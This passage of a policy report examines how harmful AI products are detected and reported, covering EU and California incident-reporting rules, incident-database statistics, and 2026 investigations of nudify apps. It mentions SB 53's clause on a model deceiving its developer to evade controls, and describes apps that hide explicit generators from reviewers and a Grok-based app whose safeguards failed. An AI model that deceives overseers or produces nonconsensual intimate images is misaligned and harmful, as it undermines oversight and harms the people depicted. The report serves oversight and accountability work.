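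Even after the delay, Article 73 will not cover many of the products in this report, because customer-service bots and companion apps are usually not high-risk. A talking toy can be high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess it before sale.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires companies that train the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The July 2025 text of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets the same deadlines as Article 73 and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

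Under the Code, a model's provider should also look for incidents involving other companies' products in news reports, social media and incident databases, and tell downstream developers and users how to report them. The provider could therefore learn of the burned child from the newspaper or the AIID, but Article 73 does not require the toy maker to tell the provider.

Companies have begun to use the EU's reporting system. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI filed in 2026 and that the EU AI Act may not have required. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

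California's SB 53 covers only developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

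SB 53's reporting deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deception clause is unusual because it can require a report before anyone is hurt. New York's RAISE Act will use the same definition from 2027. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a toy that burns one child falls far below the threshold.

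| Rule | Who reports | Would the burned child trigger a report? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The toy maker | If the toy is high-risk and the burn is serious | National authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | The model's provider | If the burn is serious, the model is among those covered and the provider learns that it was involved | AI Office |
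| California, SB 53 | The frontier developer | No | Office of Emergency Services |

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports, though California's provides for anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two EU articles go to different bodies, which have no mandate to combine or share them. A public database will therefore still have to rely largely on news coverage.

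The forms may not help connect a product with its model either. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission asks for the product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software version. The OECD's proposed form has a question about whether several interacting systems were involved, which is closer to what an investigator of a third-party product needs to know.

These deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't make companies discover harms any sooner. A toy maker that never reviews its toys' conversations could comply with a 15-day deadline and still report a harm a year after it began.

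### Patterns, memory and rates

The best argument for incident databases is that they preserve evidence that would otherwise disappear. A company can withdraw a toy and delete its web page, and the provider will soon delete the conversations. An AIID record keeps the full text of news articles about an incident, so the maker of a new talking bear can look up how earlier ones failed, and a tester can turn those failures into test questions. Both uses need only one well-documented case.

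Databases can also show which kinds of harm the news is covering. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's events into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some are getting a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking one. This is useful for deciding what to investigate, but coverage is not a measure of harm.

Incident counts are much weaker evidence of whether products are becoming more dangerous. The AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and 1,460 by mid-2026. The increase could be due to more harm per use, more people using AI, or more volunteers submitting articles. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

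To measure a rate, a researcher needs to know how often people were exposed to the risk. Mengesha and colleagues estimated this for US conversations in which people sought help from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful or inadequate answer | 2.4 million | 4 million |
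| Share with such an answer | 60% | 33% |

The number of AIID incidents rose sixfold and the estimated number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds, but their share of all conversations fell by almost half. Someone who had only the incident count would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, even though each conversation was probably becoming safer.

These estimates are rough because they rely mainly on OpenAI's own figures and assume that other companies' chatbots have similar users and give similar answers, although companion apps popular with teenagers may do worse. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 59 per cent probability that use was growing while harm per use was falling, a 32 per cent probability that there was no clear trend, and a 10 per cent probability that both use and harm per use were growing.

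Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons over time are more reliable than single counts, because a bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out. That is true, but the biases in these databases can change. The OECD changed its method for AIM in November 2024, and AIID editors can change a company's total by merging two entries for it. The most active submitter in the 2025 analysis had supplied 23 per cent of the AIID's incidents. If a volunteer like that stopped for a year, the count could fall sharply even if the products were no safer.

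## Coverage, cost and speed compared on the same cases

A database record shows that a product did harm, but not which method could have found it first. Comparing the methods on speed requires products that several of them could have caught. "Nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs without their consent, are a good example because several groups looked for them in the same two app stores in 2026.

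### A year of nudify apps

*Broken Promises*, published on 27 January by the US watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reports the year's first large search. The group searched Apple's and Google's app stores for words such as "nudify" and added apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC. Its testers gave each app an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and tried to get the app to undress her. They found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could show a woman naked or in very little clothing. Google removed 31 of them, and Apple removed 27 or 28, depending on whose count is used. Apple later restored two, according to Bonifield (2026).

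When this warning came, Bodiva, an App Store app with templates for removing clothes, had been available for about 11 months. RemakeFace, a face-swapping app, came out in 2024, so it had been available for between 13 and 25 months. The true detection delays may be shorter, because the developers could have added the harmful features after launch.

Bizo Mobile, the Polish maker of a dress-up app with more than 10 million downloads, acted faster than either store. It learned of the problem when the testers asked for comment, and it released a stricter Android version on 23 January, four days before the report came out.

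In April the Tech Transparency Project published *Dangerous by Design*, for which it tested the top ten results for seven search terms in Apple's and Google's app stores. Of the 46 apps in Apple's store, 18 could undress women in images, as could 20 of the 49 on Google Play. The stores' autocomplete suggestions led to more such apps. Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. By early June the two companies had also removed 43 apps flagged by Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. In July San Francisco sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 listings (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify*, 2026).

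Repeating the same few searches measured the stores' search filters better than it measured the number of nudify apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that common search terms still turned up nudify apps in March but no longer did in June. However, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), published on 19 October, found 135 such apps using test accounts registered to a 13-year-old. By then, both stores blocked searches for "nudify" and "undress", but not for phrases such as "AI photo editor".

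These counts don't show whether nudify apps became more common during the year. The October search used 14 terms and tested the first 15 results for each, so it would have found more apps even if nothing had changed. The counts also depend on how a nudify app is defined. RemakeFace no longer produced nudity when the testers returned to it for the April report, but it still put women in bikinis, which the group considers a breach of Google's rules. Kindroid, a companion app, refused a request for a topless picture and then supplied a bikini picture, and its maker replied that swimwear is not sexual content.

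### Apps that hide from reviewers

Searching and testing can both fail when an app shows different people different things. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) describes a network that WIRED and the non-profit AI Forensics exposed in November. One of its apps, Viefur, offered to turn pet photos into portraits. After installation, an app in the network sent a server the user's language, a unique identifier and the source of the download. The server's response determined whether the app showed the advertised features or an explicit image generator. One apparent trigger for the generator was downloading the app after clicking a sexual deepfake advertisement on Facebook or Instagram.

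A crawler would have saved a listing for pet portraits, and a mystery shopper who found Viefur through the store's search page would probably have seen pet portraits too. Apple gives a different reason for its own failure. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) quotes an Apple statement saying that developers replaced the content after Apple approved the apps. Both explanations can be true, since whoever runs the server can change what it sends and to whom. Retesting approved apps would catch a change that affects everyone, but catching content reserved for people who clicked an advertisement requires a tester who clicks it.

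AI Forensics identified disguised apps by examining an app's code and the settings of related websites. 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, reports that the researchers found 444 app records this way, of which 27 were still on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store on 11 September. They also found more than 84,000 matching advertisements in Meta's public ad library.

A Google Play user had complained in a review that DiffAI, which had over 100,000 downloads, contained templates for making child sexual abuse material. A program that searched user reviews for such complaints could have flagged the app without getting past its disguise.

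Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it, while Apple removed 19 after the journalists supplied the network's domains. Google may have better checks for this kind of app or have received an earlier tip.

### A chat app built on Grok

Most nudify apps don't tell users whose model they run on, but one in the April tests did. Uncensored AI – No Filter Chat, an App Store app for private chats and photo editing, displayed a notice that xAI might process the user's messages and images. A tester uploaded a picture of a woman, typed "Show this person topless" and got an image of her naked from the waist up.

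By then xAI had known for months that people were misusing its Grok model this way. On 9 January, xAI limited Grok's image tool on X to paying users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). In the April tests, Grok's own app refused to undress anyone, but the safeguards that worked there evidently did not protect every product built on Grok.

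Uncensored AI's developer told the Tech Transparency Project that they had not known Grok could produce such images and had tightened the moderation settings. The app's name then changed to Chat AI – Simple AI and its age rating rose from 16+ to 18+, but it still used Grok. xAI did not respond to the group's questions.

xAI was better placed than anyone to catch this earlier. The request was explicit, the picture came from its own model, and nobody needed fingerprinting to connect the two. A crawler could also have picked out the words "uncensored" and "no filter" in the app's name, though only a test could show what they meant.

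Companion apps are harder to judge from a single request. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* reports that the app stores carry almost 500 of them and that researchers found many had weak protections against imitating real people. In April, the Tech Transparency Project's testers created companions from photographs but did not talk to them. Such a test can reveal a missing image filter, but it can't show whether a companion makes a lonely user more dependent over several months.

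The dates are clearer for Snap's My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology. Outside testers reported its bad advice to minors in March 2023, about two weeks after launch and a month before the date in its incident record. Snap could have found the problem sooner because it had real users' messages and declared ages, while the testers had only their own conversations.

| Product | First available | First public warning | Method | Response | Afterwards |
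|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodiva | February 2025 | January 2026 | Store search and test | Stores removed many of the reported apps | Unknown |
| RemakeFace | 2024 | January 2026 | Store search and test | Nudity blocked by April | Still on Google Play in April |
| Viefur and linked apps | Unknown | November 2026 | Code analysis and ad search | Apple removed 19 apps | Similar apps still appearing |
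| Uncensored AI | Unknown | April 2026 | Store search and test | Developer tightened settings | Renamed, still using Grok |
| My AI | February 2023 | March 2023 | Outside test | Snap told investors of the risk in October | Still running in August |
| Kumma | Unknown | November 2025 | Mystery shopping | OpenAI suspended the maker | On sale again after about ten days |
| Romance-scam bot | Unknown | June 2025 | Outsider read its Telegram channel | Anthropic identified it | Unknown |

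Outsiders gave the first public warning in every case. That doesn't mean they are usually faster than providers, because a provider that blocks a harmful product in its first week has no reason to publish the case. But the dates show that outsiders still found serious problems despite the companies' own checks, sometimes many months after launch.

### The methods side by side

"Not measured" marks cells for which no general figure is available.

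| Method | What it observes | Main blind spot | Cost basis | Typical detection delay | Misuse caught best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Listings, public code, open servers | Unlisted products and hidden features | Crawling time and manual checks | Not measured | Products that advertise a harmful purpose |
| Fingerprinting | Which model answers | Mixed or fine-tuned models | About $1 or less per audit of a plain API | Not measured | Secretly substituted models |
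| Mystery shopping | The tester's own conversations | Rare, slow or hidden failures | Purchases and staff time | Not measured | Well-meant products that fail |
| Usage statistics | Counts across many customers | Individual products | Not measured | Not measured | Broad changes in use |
| Conversation clustering | Topics across many conversations | Rare uses and small products | About $49 per 100,000 short conversations, plus staff | Not measured | Coordinated abuse |
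| Misuse detection in API traffic | Requests, answers and account details | Harm that depends on outside context | Computing and reviewers; totals not measured | Seconds for a request; not measured for a product | Openly harmful requests |
| Vetting and enforcement | What developers declare, and known violations | Developers who lie | Reviewers' time; totals not measured | Not measured, but can precede launch | Honest developers of risky products |
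| Incident databases | Published accounts of harm | Harm that nobody reports | Editors' and volunteers' time; totals not measured | Median of 117 days from harm to listed date | Visible, newsworthy harm |

The delay column has the most gaps, because companies seldom publish the dates needed to fill it.

The testing time needed to find a harmful app is easier to estimate, and it depends heavily on how well someone has narrowed the search. The April investigation tested 95 listings and found 38 that could undress women, or one for every 2.5 tests. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* covers a working paper in which researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could make nude images of people without their consent, or one for every 1.4 tests. If a test takes 20 minutes, finding each harmful listing would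 take about 50 minutes in the first study, and finding each harmful app about 28 minutes in the second.

A provider's reviewers can spend longer than that finding a single harmful request. At the 0.9 per cent precision of the earlier classifier example, a reviewer who spends a minute on each flag needs nearly two hours to find a true one. With the second automated check, that falls to about two minutes. However, a true flag may reveal only one bad request, while a successful test shows that a product will respond the same way to anyone.

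### What several methods cover together

Adding more methods may cover few additional products if the methods observe mostly the same ones. Suppose three methods can observe 40, 30 and 20 per cent of harmful products. If they are independent, the chance that a harmful product escapes all three is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336, so together they cover about 66 per cent. If the first method already observes every product that the other two do, the total is only 40 per cent. With no overlap, it is 90 per cent.

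The value of another method therefore depends on how many products it covers that the others miss. A fourth method that covers 30 per cent of products adds only 6 percentage points if the others already cover four-fifths of those products, while one that covers 10 per cent adds the full 10 if the others cover none of them.

A method can also observe a harmful product without recognising the harm. If each of the three original methods recognises half the harmful products it can observe, their detection rates are 20, 15 and 10 per cent. Even if the methods are independent, together they will catch 1 − 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 39 per cent, of harmful products.

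The Tech Transparency Project's January count found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Because 38 were in both, the 102 listings represent 64 different apps. Searching Google Play alone would have found 55 of the 64, or 86 per cent, so the Apple search added nine. The Apple search was still necessary for getting listings removed from Apple's store.

The capture-recapture formula would estimate 68 apps in total from that overlap (55 × 47 / 38), implying that the group had missed only four. The formula fails here because developers often publish in both stores and the group used similar search terms in each. In October the group found 135 apps, although some may have been new.

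Searching outside the stores would probably have added more than another search within them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue used ordinary search engines to find 181 nudify websites, which together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. It thinks the true number of tools is probably much larger. A digital forensics researcher quoted in a Bloomberg article carried by the Daily Herald said many teenagers already know how to reach such services directly or through messaging apps.

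Monitors can also find these services through their advertisements, though some services rely on advertising much more than others. Display advertising brought the ten most visited websites only 2.7 per cent of their traffic, while Instagram ads brought Crushmate 90 per cent (404 Media, *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic*). Removing the advertisements would therefore hurt Crushmate far more than it would hurt most of the top ten. Searching ad libraries could still reveal services that get few visitors from advertising, because a monitor needs only one advertisement to find a site.

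Viefur shows why the methods' shared blind spots matter as much as their shared coverage. The same disguise can defeat store review, a crawl of listings and a test that starts from the store's search page. Starting the test from an advertisement instead is a small change that could reveal what these methods miss.

A provider or store could find out how much its methods overlap by taking a year's confirmed cases and recording every method that flagged each one, not just the first. It should include cases that outsiders reported, since a company that counts only its own discoveries will overestimate its coverage.

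### Passing a case from one method to the next

Methods can also achieve more together when one supplies what another needs. A crawl can narrow hundreds of thousands of apps to a type that is easy to misuse, and testers can then find out which of those apps have working safeguards. The crawl is useful even when the listings look harmless, as with one face-swapping app that described itself as a way to make friends laugh.

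Reporting test results to an app store also works, at least for the apps named. Apple once removed three apps only after 404 Media sent it links to them. Reporting does little to stop the same developer's next app, and it may not disable copies already installed. In October the Tech Transparency Project found that apps removed from the stores still worked on its test phones.

A model provider can stop those copies if they depend on its API, so reporting tests to the provider is also useful. For Uncensored AI, the testers knew the provider (xAI), the exact request and roughly when they had made it. xAI could have used these details to search its logs, find the developer's account and check whether other users had made similar images. No public information shows whether it did.

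Testers should alert the provider within days, before it deletes the text. The evidence itself can also be a problem. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue did not keep the intimate images it came across, partly because of the legal risk and partly to avoid harming the people in them again. The Tech Transparency Project used artificial women to avoid involving real ones. Testers can usually send the provider the wording and time of the request without the image.

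Handovers often fail because the recipient doesn't remember earlier warnings. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* examined 11,336 advertisements. At least 5,909 of them promoted domains or publishers already reported to Meta, so more than half should have been easy to recognise from the start. Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent of the advertisements. Crushmate was harder to counter because it bought advertisements through new Facebook pages and used new web addresses that redirected to the same service. Matching names and addresses is not enough against such an operator. The website settings that AI Forensics compared, or shared payment details, would be harder to change.

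Companies may also fail to warn each other. Meta says it banned the operator of the Viefur network in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026), a summary of WIRED's report. That was at least ten months before the report came out and Apple's removal of 19 apps became public. Those apps may have been newer than the ban, but a list of the operator's domains could still have helped Apple. Since Apple acted after journalists supplied such a list, it either had not received one from Meta or had not used it. Rao and colleagues identify the lack of shared information on data, model components and incidents as a problem for every kind of monitoring.

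Money may be another obstacle. The Tech Transparency Project suggests that the stores are less vigilant because they earn from these apps. The apps in its January report had earned $117 million in total, and the stores take up to 30 per cent of in-app purchases, so their share was at most about $35 million, a small sum for Apple and Google. The October apps had earned $3.9 billion, of which the stores could have received over $1 billion, but much of that revenue may have come from harmless features. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much the money influenced them.

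Passing cases to incident databases causes much less delay. On 26 July the Tech Transparency Project linked thousands of nudify advertisements to GatherOne, one of Meta's main advertising partners in China. The OECD's database entry, *Meta Platforms Hosted Thousands of AI 'Nudify' App Ads* (2026), is dated the next day.

Testers need an answer from the provider in return. If it says it found the account and changed a filter, they can rerun the same request to see whether the change worked. If it says the traffic wasn't its own, they can ask another provider before that provider's logs expire.
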